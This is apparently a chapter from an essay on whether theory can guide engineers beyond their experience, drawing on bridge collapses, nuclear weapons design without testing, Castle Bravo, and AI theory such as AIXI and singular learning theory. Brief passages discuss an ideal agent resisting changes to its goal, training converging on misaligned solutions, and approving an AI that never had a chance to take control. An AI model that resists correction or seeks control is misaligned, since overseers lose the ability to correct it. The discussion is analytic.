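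Thermodynamics helped explain why burst boilers did so much damage. In 1863 the astronomer George Airy calculated that a cubic foot of water at a boiler pressure of 60 pounds per square inch could release about as much destructive energy as a pound of gunpowder. But the rules that prevented bursts came mostly from mechanics, tests of materials and inspection. So the example supports the value of theory in a broad sense, but only weakly supports that of thermodynamics. It also suggests that theory and inspection work best together, since inspectors can use a formula to decide which measurements matter.

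### Bridges beyond their designers' experience

A boiler inspector can test each boiler beyond its working pressure. Bridge engineers can test parts and models, but they can rarely test a whole bridge to failure. In 1977 two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, studied how designs fail when engineers extend them step by step. Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle* summarises their study of 143 accidents. In the most prominent cases, a bridge of a well-established type eventually collapsed because of a weakness in that type. Sibly and Walker argued that the first designers of a new type are cautious, but their successors make it longer or lighter until an effect that was once too small to matter determines whether the bridge stands.

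Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester rested on girders of a type that engineers had used for years on shorter spans. Each span was 98 feet long, and each girder was made of three iron castings bolted end to end, with wrought-iron bars along the sides to strengthen it. On 24 May 1847, workmen laid broken stone on the deck to protect its timbers from hot cinders. A girder broke under a train that evening, and five people died.

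Sibly and Walker thought the girder twisted and buckled sideways. For a slender beam with a fixed cross-section and a load in the middle, the load that breaks it by bending is proportional to 1/L, where L is the span, and the load that makes it buckle sideways is proportional to 1/L². Suppose that the buckling load is three times the bending load at a span of 33 feet. The two loads are then equal at about 99 feet, and a longer beam buckles first. An engineer who checked only bending would be right at every span up to that length, and each successful bridge would make the engineer more confident in an incomplete check.

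Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. Stephenson argued that the train had left the rails and struck the girder, and some modern engineers think a crack grew from a sharp corner in the casting as trains crossed. The official investigators objected that cast iron and wrought iron could not be relied on to share a load. If a fatigue crack caused the collapse, the Dee bridge is a weaker example of an effect that grows with span, but it would still show that a few months of safe crossings had proved little. A royal commission spent the next two years investigating iron in railway bridges, and engineers stopped using trussed cast-iron girders for long spans.

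At Quebec, the builders had better theory and more warning. The original plan called for a main span of 1,600 feet. *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, in Structure magazine, reports that the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, recommended 1,800 feet to save time and money on the piers. He also cut the design wind load from 56 to 30 pounds per square foot. The higher figure came from the Forth Bridge in Scotland, whose designers had adopted it after wind brought down the Tay Bridge.

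Lengthening a span by an eighth does more than add an eighth to the forces in it. If the weight per foot stays the same, the bending effect of the bridge's own weight grows with the square of the span:

(1,800 / 1,600)² ≈ 1.27.

That is an increase of 27 per cent, not counting the weight of the extra steel that the longer span needs. According to BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks, the engineers never properly checked their early calculations against the final design, and the bridge weighed far more than it could bear.

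The Quebec Bridge design was untried because it used so little steel for so long a span. The Forth Bridge, open since 1890, had main spans nearly as long, at about 1,710 feet, but its designers had used enormous steel tubes for the parts under compression. Quebec's designers used much lighter members made of plates laced together.

In the summer of 1907 the site engineers noticed that some of those members were bending, and that the bends grew as the work went on. People argued over whether the bends had been there before the steel went up. On 29 August one of the engineers, Norman McLure, reached Cooper in New York, and Cooper telegraphed the bridge company to put no more load on the structure. Nobody stopped the work in time, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 men.

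Before the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, people on the project saw warning signs but could not agree quickly enough on what they meant. The royal commission concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to build such a bridge economically, though they could build a safe one by using a lot more metal. The second bridge was therefore much heavier. Its central section fell into the river in 1916 while workers were lifting it, killing 13, but a replacement went up the following year and the bridge is still in use.

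The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), a blog review of a book by the engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes his view that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any structural failures, because people had usually not considered the relevant possibility or had done something plainly rash. The Dee collapse fits this view if Sibly and Walker are right about it. Quebec is partly an exception, since simply recalculating the weight would have revealed the error.

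### Designing nuclear weapons with tests

The physicists who came to Los Alamos in 1943 had an unusually good theory for an untried project. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and explosives expert, had argued that an atomic bomb would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one. The physicists calculated that it would have at least a thousand times the force, and the first test, in July 1945, proved them right. In this case, explicit theory predicted the result of a new kind of weapon better than an experienced practitioner did.

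The same physicists badly misjudged how hard it would be to build the bomb. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe this in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), first published as a paper in 1995. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

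The first plutonium samples came in tiny amounts from cyclotrons, and the physicists planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In spring 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons because it contained more of a heavier isotope. They had expected the isotope to be present, but not to emit so many neutrons. The bomb would probably have gone off too early and fizzled, so they dropped the design that July.

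The Los Alamos physicists turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Few of them knew the physics of flowing materials well, and their early work on the problem was too formal. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, supplied most of the simple physical intuitions they needed. James Tuck, who had worked on armour-piercing charges, suggested shaping the blast with explosive lenses. Both men applied skills from other fields to a device that nobody had built.

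By the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers had computer programs, called cod, that ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff about their use of these codes. Although the basic physics was not in dispute, the designers said they could not write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. They said a code accounted for at most 95 per cent of what happened, and sometimes only half. The hardest part to predict was boosting, in which a small amount of fusion strengthens the fission explosion that sets off the rest of a hydrogen bomb.

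So the designers adjusted their codes to fit the results of tests. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the bomb's yield came within 25 per cent of it. Even an exact match did not show that a code was right, because instruments close to the bomb were destroyed and most measurements gave only a total. Several different models could produce the same total, and one of them might still be badly wrong under other conditions, just as two functions that agree at 0, 1, 2 and 3 can differ at other points.

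The designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small differences mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, received 150 to 200 requests a month per weapon system to judge whether a nick or scratch on a component was serious. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One man tried to write the knowledge down in a secret textbook but gave up.

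Livermore's early failures suggest that much of this knowledge was unwritten. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and the first was so weak that it left its tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Its first success came in March 1955.

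Livermore's failures don't show that people with good documents can't build a known design, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core. Other countries' first bombs all seem to have worked, generally without much personal help from earlier programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their argument. Practitioners elsewhere could apparently rebuild the missing skill, but only with years of their own experiments.

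Designers also had a motive to stress judgement, because they were resisting a test ban that threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes.

The United States had already stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961, and several older designers left towards the end of that period. Those who remained recalled that designers, especially the young ones, began to trust their calculations more while they had no tests to check them against. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how much the radioactive decay of tritium, a gas used in boosting, would weaken ageing weapons.

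### Keeping weapons without tests

The United States stopped nuclear testing again in September 1992. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1987, describes what followed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. In the 1980s the weapons laboratories had insisted that they could not be sure ageing weapons would work without testing them. Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer, disagreed and told Congress that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable by replacing old weapons with new copies of tested designs.

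In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had the laboratory directors argue their case against Kidder and two other physicists. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year. It paid for supercomputers, a giant laser, X-ray machines for studying implosions, and underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Gusterson writes that within a decade Livermore had gone from calling tests essential to saying that it could manage without them.

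This might mean that tests were never as necessary as the laboratories had claimed, or that people were readier to find simulation adequate once someone was paying for it. Knowing whether the weapons still work would decide between these explanations, but nobody has detonated one to find out. The end of testing therefore shows how an institution replaces one source of confidence with another, but not whether the replacement is as good.

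The end of nuclear testing changed what designers learned to do. McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*, reports from fieldwork at Los Alamos that newcomers had trained, and seniors had proved themselves, by designing a device and taking it to the test site. One cycle could take from six months to five years. Because new weapons kept replacing old ones, the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years. After 1992 the weapons grew old, and one designer said that designers had become assessors, who judge whether a defect matters. A senior designer told McNamara that nobody certified the experts from the laboratories and the military who met once a year to certify the weapons. Gusterson thinks Livermore has since found new forms of apprenticeship around its experiments. Some of its former staff were less sure, and one retired designer compared an inexperienced colleague with a computer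 code to a drunk driver convinced of his own good judgement.

The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that compresses tiny capsules of fuel until they fuse, provides one outside check on the codes. Its then director had predicted that it would reach ignition, with more energy coming out than the laser put in, by late 2012. That year the Department of Energy complained that the shots were falling short of what the codes predicted. Ignition came in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The codes had been too optimistic about a new kind of experiment, and a decade of trials corrected this, so comparing predictions with experiments still mattered where it was possible. This evidence applies less directly to warheads, which differ from fuel capsules and whose codes are backed by a large archive of test results.

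Kidder became a critic of stewardship too. He had wanted exact copies of old designs, but the laboratories let weapons change during refurbishment and rely on judgement to decide that the changes are harmless. Exact copies are hard to make, however. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that production documents had never been complete enough to guarantee the same result twice, and that plant workers learned to fill the gaps.

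In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) criticise a drive to speed up production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. They argue that the government is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. If they are right, making new pits brings back the problem of copying the originals accurately and does little to reduce the problem of ageing.

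The government has also raised the possibility of testing again. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses President Trump's instruction to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, which left it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. Their view makes sense only if American designers still benefit greatly from the more than 1,000 tests conducted up to 1992. But a designer who was 30 at the last of those tests was 64 in 2026, and later designers know the tests only through the data.

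People who had to approve a very capable AI system without ever giving it a real chance to take control would be in a worse position than the weapons designers, who had watched hundreds of real tests before they had to stop testing.

### Successes that nobody counts

The main bridge failures in Sibly and Walker's study came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Five famous failures hand-picked from 143 accidents are weak evidence that one generation of engineers learns from a disaster and the next grows careless. If the pattern had continued, another failure would have come around 2000. The new Millennium footbridge in London did sway alarmingly under its first crowds that June, but it did not collapse as the Quebec Bridge had in 1907, and its engineers closed it, added dampers and reopened it.

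Some failures are missing from the list because people hid them. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* describes a box-girder bridge that fell at Zeulenroda in East Germany in 1973, killing four people. The authorities kept the collapse secret because it happened on the anniversary of the building of the Berlin Wall, and it became known only after the Wall came down.

The larger gap in the evidence is in cases where practice carried over successfully. When the George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931, its main span of 3,500 feet was nearly twice as long as any before it, and it has carried traffic ever since. Successes like this don't prompt inquiries, so they rarely appear in studies of how practice fails.

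Studying only failures can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 bridges go beyond earlier experience, and that four of these and four of the other 800 collapse. Someone who studies only the eight collapses will find that half involved going beyond earlier experience. Doing so did raise the risk of collapse, from 0.5 to 2 per cent, but 98 per cent of the bridges that went beyond earlier experience stayed up. Neither rate can be calculated from the collapses alone. Of the four histories here, only the surgeons' includes a proper count of the operations that went well, and it also shows early failure and quick relearning most clearly.

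Even a full count of bridges would list some near failures as successes. If Cooper's warning had reached Quebec a few hours earlier, and the builders had stopped work and strengthened the bent members, the first Quebec Bridge might now count as a success.

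## Cases in which theory carried a hidden assumption

The 1940 failure on Sibly and Walker's list was the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which fell four months after it opened. Recalculating the weight would have revealed the error at Quebec, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was sound according to the theory of suspension bridges, on which its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority. It is therefore a harder case for the view that theory can guide engineers beyond their experience.

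### A slender deck at Tacoma Narrows

The cables of a suspension bridge change shape under traffic, sinking where the load is and rising elsewhere. Engineers used to limit this by building deep trusses along the deck. According to STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), New York's Williamsburg Bridge (1903), with trusses 40 feet deep, was the last major bridge built by the older method of calculation. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan had worked out that the cables and the deck resist a load together. Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge.

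In simplified form, Melan's deflection theory balances a load p on each foot of deck against two kinds of resistance:

EI · y″″ − H · y″ = p.

Here y is how far each point of the deck sinks, EI is the stiffness of the truss or girder, H is the pull in the cables, and each prime means differentiating once along the bridge. If the load comes in waves with humps ℓ feet long, the girder's resistance divided by the cables' resistance is

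EI · π² / (H · ℓ²).

On a long span with tight cables this ratio is small, so a deep truss adds little. The pull in the cables depends on the weight w of each foot of bridge, the span L and the sag f:

H = wL² / 8f.

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state, had designed a bridge with a span of 2,600 feet, a sag of 260 feet and 25-foot trusses, which makes H equal to 3,250w. Moisseiff lengthened the span to 2,800 feet and cut the sag to 232 feet. This raises H to 4,224w, so his cables would pull 30 per cent harder for the same weight per foot. He also replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep. Eldridge had estimated $11 million, and the government grant and loan for Moisseiff's version came to $6.4 million.

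| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of truss or girder (feet) | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 209 |
| Eldridge's design for Tacoma | 2,600 | 25 | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows as built, 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |
| Tacoma Narrows replacement, 1950 | 2,800 | 33 | 85 |

Engineers treated wind on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as a steady sideways push. In 1938 three reviewers wrote that the only limit on how narrow the bridge could be was how much sideways movement drivers would tolerate. They thought the span could safely have been even longer. They hadn't had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, but explained that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff", who had never before been chief engineer of a suspension bridge. A fourth reviewer, T. L. Condron,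 admitted that he wasn't qualified to check such a long span. He thought the design was probably sound, but its narrowness bothered him and he recommended widening it. The state built the bridge without widening it.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was designed for winds of 120 miles an hour (STRUCTURE, 2018), but it fell on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 42. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so the steady push that morning was about an eighth of the design load ((42/120)² ≈ 0.12). *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of a federal investigation, found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered. It added that rules for static forces need not apply to dynamic ones (conclusions reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). The equation above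 has no term that varies with time, so it can't describe a deck that moves, disturbs the air by moving, and so takes more energy out of the wind.

Earlier engineers knew that wind could destroy a suspension bridge. It had wrecked the Wheeling Bridge in 1854 and the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889, and John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable against it. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the leading designers of the 1930s blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and bad workmanship, and saw trusses as a remedy for movements caused mainly by traffic and temperature. A better theory of traffic loads therefore made deep trusses seem a waste of steel. But the trusses had also kept the deck steady in the wind, an effect nobody had included in the calculations.

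Engineers relied on a theory when they removed a safeguard that came from older practice, because they had forgotten half of what the safeguard was for. This is good evidence that a craft can contain knowledge missing from the theory that replaces it. The old wind failures were well documented, though, and any engineer could have looked them up, so the forgotten knowledge was not tacit.

### What tests and theory could have shown

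The bridge showed plenty of warning signs. Workmen noticed the movement while they were laying the deck, and after the opening drivers saw cars ahead of them disappear behind the waves in the road. When the authorities asked Moisseiff about Tacoma, he mentioned that the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge moved too. A newspaper reported that Eldridge thought the bouncing was harmless, since the centre span could rise or fall 10 feet with the temperature and was moving only about four. People who had seen the deck survive its bouncing all summer had some reason to agree.

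Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was meanwhile testing a 54-foot model of the bridge. Under some conditions it twisted. He later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said that if the real bridge moved that way, it "would be the end of the bridge". WSDOT reports that defence research delayed the study, which he finished on 2 November. The authorities accepted his proposal to fit curved plates over the flat sides of the girders, and had ordered the steel when the bridge fell on 7 November. That morning its usual up-and-down waves had suddenly changed to twisting, with the road tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other.

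Testing a moving model in a wind tunnel before construction would probably have caught the error, but designers who regarded wind as a steady push had no reason to pay for such a test.

Theory does explain how a steady wind can produce a growing motion. Let θ be the angle of twist, b the natural friction in the bridge, and a the push that the wind adds in the direction the deck is already turning. In the simplest version,

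θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0,

where the primes now mean rates of change in time and ω sets the natural rate of swinging. MIT OpenCourseWare works through the solution. When the wind is strong enough for a to exceed b, the swings grow in proportion to e^(kt), with k = (a − b)/2. If k were 0.01 per second, for example, the twisting would double about every 69 seconds, or every 14 swings at the observed rate of 12 a minute.

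*Tacoma Bridge Failure*, a 2004 physics paper, disputes the textbook explanation that the bridge collapsed from resonance, in which gusts or eddies push at the same rate as the bridge swings. It points out that the eddies would have formed about once a second, while the bridge moved once every five seconds. *Physics Today* describes how slowly physics teachers have given up the resonance explanation.

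Aircraft engineers already had much of the necessary mathematics, because wings can flutter in a similar way. Theodore Theodorsen had published a general theory of flutter in 1935. A bridge designer who knew it would have had good reason to worry but could not have used it to make a prediction, since Theodorsen's formulas apply to thin wings and the value of *a* for a blunt deck has to be measured. The details are still in dispute. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) proposes a new model and cites a complaint that one well-known account explains small twisting motions, which nobody saw, but not the large ones.

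Engineers kept deflection theory and added checks for moving air. WSDOT quotes a senior structural engineer who had no doubt that Eldridge's design would have stayed stable in the winds that destroyed Moisseiff's bridge. If so, the state could have avoided the collapse by following older practice, even though no one yet had a good theory of why it worked.

### Castle Bravo and the lithium story

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. In the usual account, given by Wellerstein (2014) in *Castle Bravo at 60*, the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would react. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons.

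The physics makes this story believable. A lithium-6 nucleus that absorbs a neutron splits into helium and tritium, and tritium is a good fusion fuel. Lithium-7 can make tritium too, but only if the neutron is fast:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, explain that below 3 million electronvolts only lithium-6 makes tritium. At 14 million, the energy of neutrons from the main fusion reaction, lithium-7 makes about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. The lithium-7 reaction also releases a neutron with less energy, which can go on to split lithium-6. Experiments with neutrons below 3 million electronvolts would not have shown that lithium-7 makes tritium.

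Physicists express the likelihood of such a reaction as a cross section, measured here in millibarns. A paper published on the day of the test estimated 50 for one way of making tritium from lithium-7. By July an analysis at Los Alamos, based mostly on existing data, had put the figure at 325, close to the modern 302. A direct measurement later that year gave about 300. Bates and Chadwick also think physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 to have expected the reaction. More careful theoretical work could have given the designers a decent value without another explosion.

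But it wouldn't have given them the right yield. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, ran the problem on the laboratory's modern codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the explosion. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick call the usual explanation false. They suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

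Weapons designers have always adjusted their codes to fit tests, and the two laboratories probably share a lot of nuclear data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. It is still much stronger than the evidence for the lithium story. That story appeared in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular histories, apparently because there was a real error that could have explained the failed prediction, and everyone assumed it did. The designers did treat lithium-7 crudely, but a crude assumption in a failed prediction isn't necessarily what made it fail.

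The high yield was also less of a surprise than people often say. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, found that the scientists running the test had asked the designers to estimate the largest possible yield as well as the most likely one. The upper estimate, which the designers sent on 18 February, was high enough to include 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft in December 1953, using his own upper limit of more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his sense of how uncertain the device was may have saved lives.

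It didn't protect the islanders. Fallout exposed about 665 people on inhabited atolls to too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that contamination would have reached them even at the expected yield, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud nearly as tall and wide. The yield error made the harm worse but didn't cause most of it.

Bravo was a test, built to collect data rather than to serve as a weapon, and it revealed the designers' mistake at once. More laboratory measurements would have corrected the figure for lithium-7, but nobody knows what was wrong with the predicted yield, so nobody can say which measurement would have corrected it.

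### The craft of theorists

The bomb designers had to decide which reactions to calculate carefully and which to approximate. People who use any theory have to make such choices themselves, and they learn how largely from other theorists.

In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser traced how physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams, small line drawings that each stand for a term in a calculation about colliding particles. Richard Feynman presented them to a baffled audience in 1948, and the next year Freeman Dyson published rules for turning them into equations. Kaiser found that the diagrams still spread mainly through personal contact. Young physicists learned them at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Dyson was working, then taught them to colleagues and students elsewhere. Soviet physicists, who had the papers but little contact with people using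 the diagrams, adopted them years later. This history is much like that of the sapphire measurements, although the diagrams required only paper and pencil.

Physicists changed Feynman diagrams as they passed them on. By the 1960s Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley was using them while rejecting quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived the rules for them. Theorists' practical skill can evidently transfer too, even to work that contradicts the theory that first justified it.

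Published rules didn't prevent mistakes either. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the new methods to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism. Taking the value from the simplest theory as 1, the result has the form

1 + α/2π + C(α/π)²,

where α is about 1/137. They found that C was −2.973, which gives 1.001145. In 1957, after a new measurement had disagreed with this, other physicists recalculated C as −0.328, which gives 1.001160. Any specialist could in principle have checked the algebra during those seven years, but it was long and tedious, and the published answer looked reasonable.

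*Star Crushing* (2000), by the physicist and historian Daniel Kennefick, describes a case in which the answer did not look reasonable. In the mid-1990s, two theorists, James Wilson and Grant Mathews, simulated pairs of neutron stars spiralling towards each other and reported that the stars would be squeezed until they collapsed into black holes, before they touched. Wilson had long experience with computer codes at Livermore. Other specialists in relativity expected the stars' pull on each other to make them more stable, and had approximate calculations to support this. Each side had grounds to distrust the other's result, because the approximations left out strong effects and a complicated simulation could easily contain an error.

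Kennefick calls this the theoreticians' regress, after a similar argument by Collins about experiments. Theorists judge a calculation partly by whether it gives the right answer, but they may have no way to find the right answer except by calculating it. The dispute eased when another theorist, Éanna Flanagan, found a mistake in one of the equations behind the simulation. Correcting it removed most of the effect. He had reason to search that closely because so many people already disbelieved the result. This suggests that theorists' sense of which answers are plausible strongly influences which derivations get checked properly.

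### Agents outside their own world

Some AI theory concerns perfect agents. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights.

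No real machine could run AIXI, since it would need unlimited computation. AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on, exchanging only actions and observations with it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, compare this in *Embedded Agency* (2018) to a person playing a video game. A real AI system is more like a character in the game. It runs on chips that are part of its surroundings, and its operators can switch those chips off. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on a certain computer would end its own reasoning. This omission matters for alignment because asking whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down assumes that the system is part of the world.

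Hutter stated both assumptions openly, and people who defend such theories don't claim that the assumptions are true. They argue that some conclusions hold without them. In 2015 Soares used the example of chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no pure machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Nobody can run that program, but it made clear what practical programs should approximate. By analogy, if researchers can't say how to build an aligned agent even with unlimited computation, they are confused about what they want, not just short of computing power.

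Defenders also think that problems found in ideal agents tend to carry over to real systems. If a perfect maximiser of some goal would resist having the goal changed, more computing power would not remove that resistance. They expect capable systems to come closer to the ideal, because departures from it waste resources. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money.

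The chess analogy is only partly convincing. Limiting a chess player's time leaves the rules of chess unchanged, whereas putting an agent inside its environment changes the problem it has to solve. The argument about wasted resources also needs a further assumption about what sort of goals trained systems have, which has to be tested by experiment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour, even that of a robot that just twitches, maximises some function of the whole history of the world.

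Theorists have worked on relaxing the assumptions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) showed how a reasoner can hold sensible probabilities about mathematical facts it hasn't yet had time to work out. The method still needs far too much computation to be practical.

The theory of AIXI, an idealized agent, assumed that the choice of programming language hardly matters. AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the language. This dependence had seemed harmless because changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount. In 2015, fifteen years after AIXI was defined, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that some languages ruin the agent. With a badly chosen language, AIXI starts out so convinced that any departure from a fixed routine leads to disaster that it never tries one, and so never learns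 otherwise.

### When training prefers the simpler solution

Singular learning theory, an account of how networks learn, is closer to the systems people build. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to argue that training could converge on misaligned behaviour even when the training data specify aligned behaviour perfectly.

They compare two solutions that a network might learn. One is complex, aligned and slightly more accurate on the training data. The other is simple and misaligned. Call the difference in average error g and the difference in complexity c. With n training examples, the theory gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution as approximately

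c · log n − g · n.

The first term is a penalty for complexity and the second a penalty for error. The odds favour the simple solution as long as

n / log n < c / g.

Suppose that c is 50 and g is 0.01. The right-hand side is then 5,000, and with natural logarithms the two sides are equal when n is about 54,500. The simple, misaligned solution is more probable below that number of examples, and the aligned one above it. The odds change abruptly near the crossover. At 50,000 examples the expression is about +41, so the odds are about e⁴¹ to 1 for the misaligned solution. At 60,000 it is about −50, so the odds are about e⁵⁰ to 1 for the aligned one. If the difference in error were half as large, the crossover would be at about 116,700 examples.

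The result depends on several assumptions, most of which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state:

- The learner is Bayesian, which means that it weighs every possible setting of the network by how well it fits the data. Actual training follows one path towards lower error.
- There are enough examples for the approximation to hold, and the smaller terms that it leaves out cancel. If those terms came to 100 in favour of the simple solution, the crossover in the example would move to about 65,500.
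- The examples are independent of what the network does, which is not so in reinforcement learning.
- The aligned solution really does have the lowest error. If the people rating answers make systematic mistakes, more data could favour the wrong solution.
- The misaligned solution is the simpler one. If the aligned solution were simpler, the same inequality would protect it when data were scarce.

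They offer some evidence on the first assumption. Carroll and colleagues trained small networks on a regression task and found that training approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex and accurate one, as the Bayesian account suggests. In that experiment, though, the simpler solution generalised and the complex one had memorised its examples, so many users would have preferred to stop at the simpler one.

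*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an online critique, accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies to real networks, and calls an appeal to its correctness "true but boring" for realistic models. The theorem describes what happens as data increase without limit while the network stays the same size. Real networks have many parameters, and the amount of data needed to guarantee the prediction could, at worst, grow exponentially with some power of that number.

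The critique's other main objection is that the theory's exact result may not apply to realistic amounts of data. Consider a network with a single adjustable number, w. The theory measures complexity by how fast the range of good settings shrinks as the amount of data, n, grows. If the error is w², the range shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so the complexity is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly and the complexity is 1/4. Now let the error be w⁴ + 0.0001w². With unlimited data the complexity is 1/2, because the second term is larger when w is very close to zero. But settings that close to zero can't be distinguished until n is around 100 million. Until then, the network behaves as if its complexity were 1/4, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation that gives this more useful value.

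This can still work if large and tiny effects are clearly separated, as they are here. The critique argues that they often are not in realistic networks. One of its examples is rebuilding a network's table of weights from two smaller tables. The difficulty depends on a list of numbers called singular values, and the theory needs some of them to be exactly zero. In trained networks, the i-th value is often close to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth value is about 6 per cent of the first, and the next one is hardly any smaller. The values therefore have no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero, and the critique reports that a prediction based on such a cutoff fails badly.

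Its other example is a network that learns to add numbers on a clock face. A different theory, which treats each neuron's weights as random draws from one distribution, makes correct predictions there, and the leading term is unrelated to the kind of valley that the singular theory describes. The critique praises this research group's experiments and objects mainly to treating them as confirmation of the theorem.

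### Whether anyone inspects a stated assumption

Supporters of theory can reply that everyone relies on hidden assumptions, and that theorists at least write some of their assumptions down, where others can inspect them. The last two examples support this reply. The critique gives cases in which the conditions of a published theorem fail, and Leike and Hutter did much the same with a definition. A researcher's sense that a training run looks healthy can't be tested in this way because it isn't written down.

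At Tacoma Narrows, however, anyone reading Melan's equation could see that it had no time term. Three of the four engineers who reviewed the design said its narrowness was no cause for concern. At Los Alamos, most of the data needed for a good lithium-7 figure were available before the Bravo test, but they weren't analyzed until four months after it. The actual cause of the error in the yield calculation also went unexamined, and seventy years later specialists can only guess at it. Like Soares's Newtonian, people can list only the assumptions they have thought of, and these failures came from things nobody had thought to include. A proof checker would have caught the algebra mistake in Karplus and Kroll's calculation, but not the omission in Moisseiff's.

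How closely reviewers inspect a theory also depends on the pressures they face. The Tacoma bridge reviewers were short of time and in awe of the designer, and only the cheaper design had funding. The critic of singular learning theory had no such pressures. If a company had a model ready to release and a theorem that appeared to justify releasing it, its reviewers might face pressures more like those at Tacoma.

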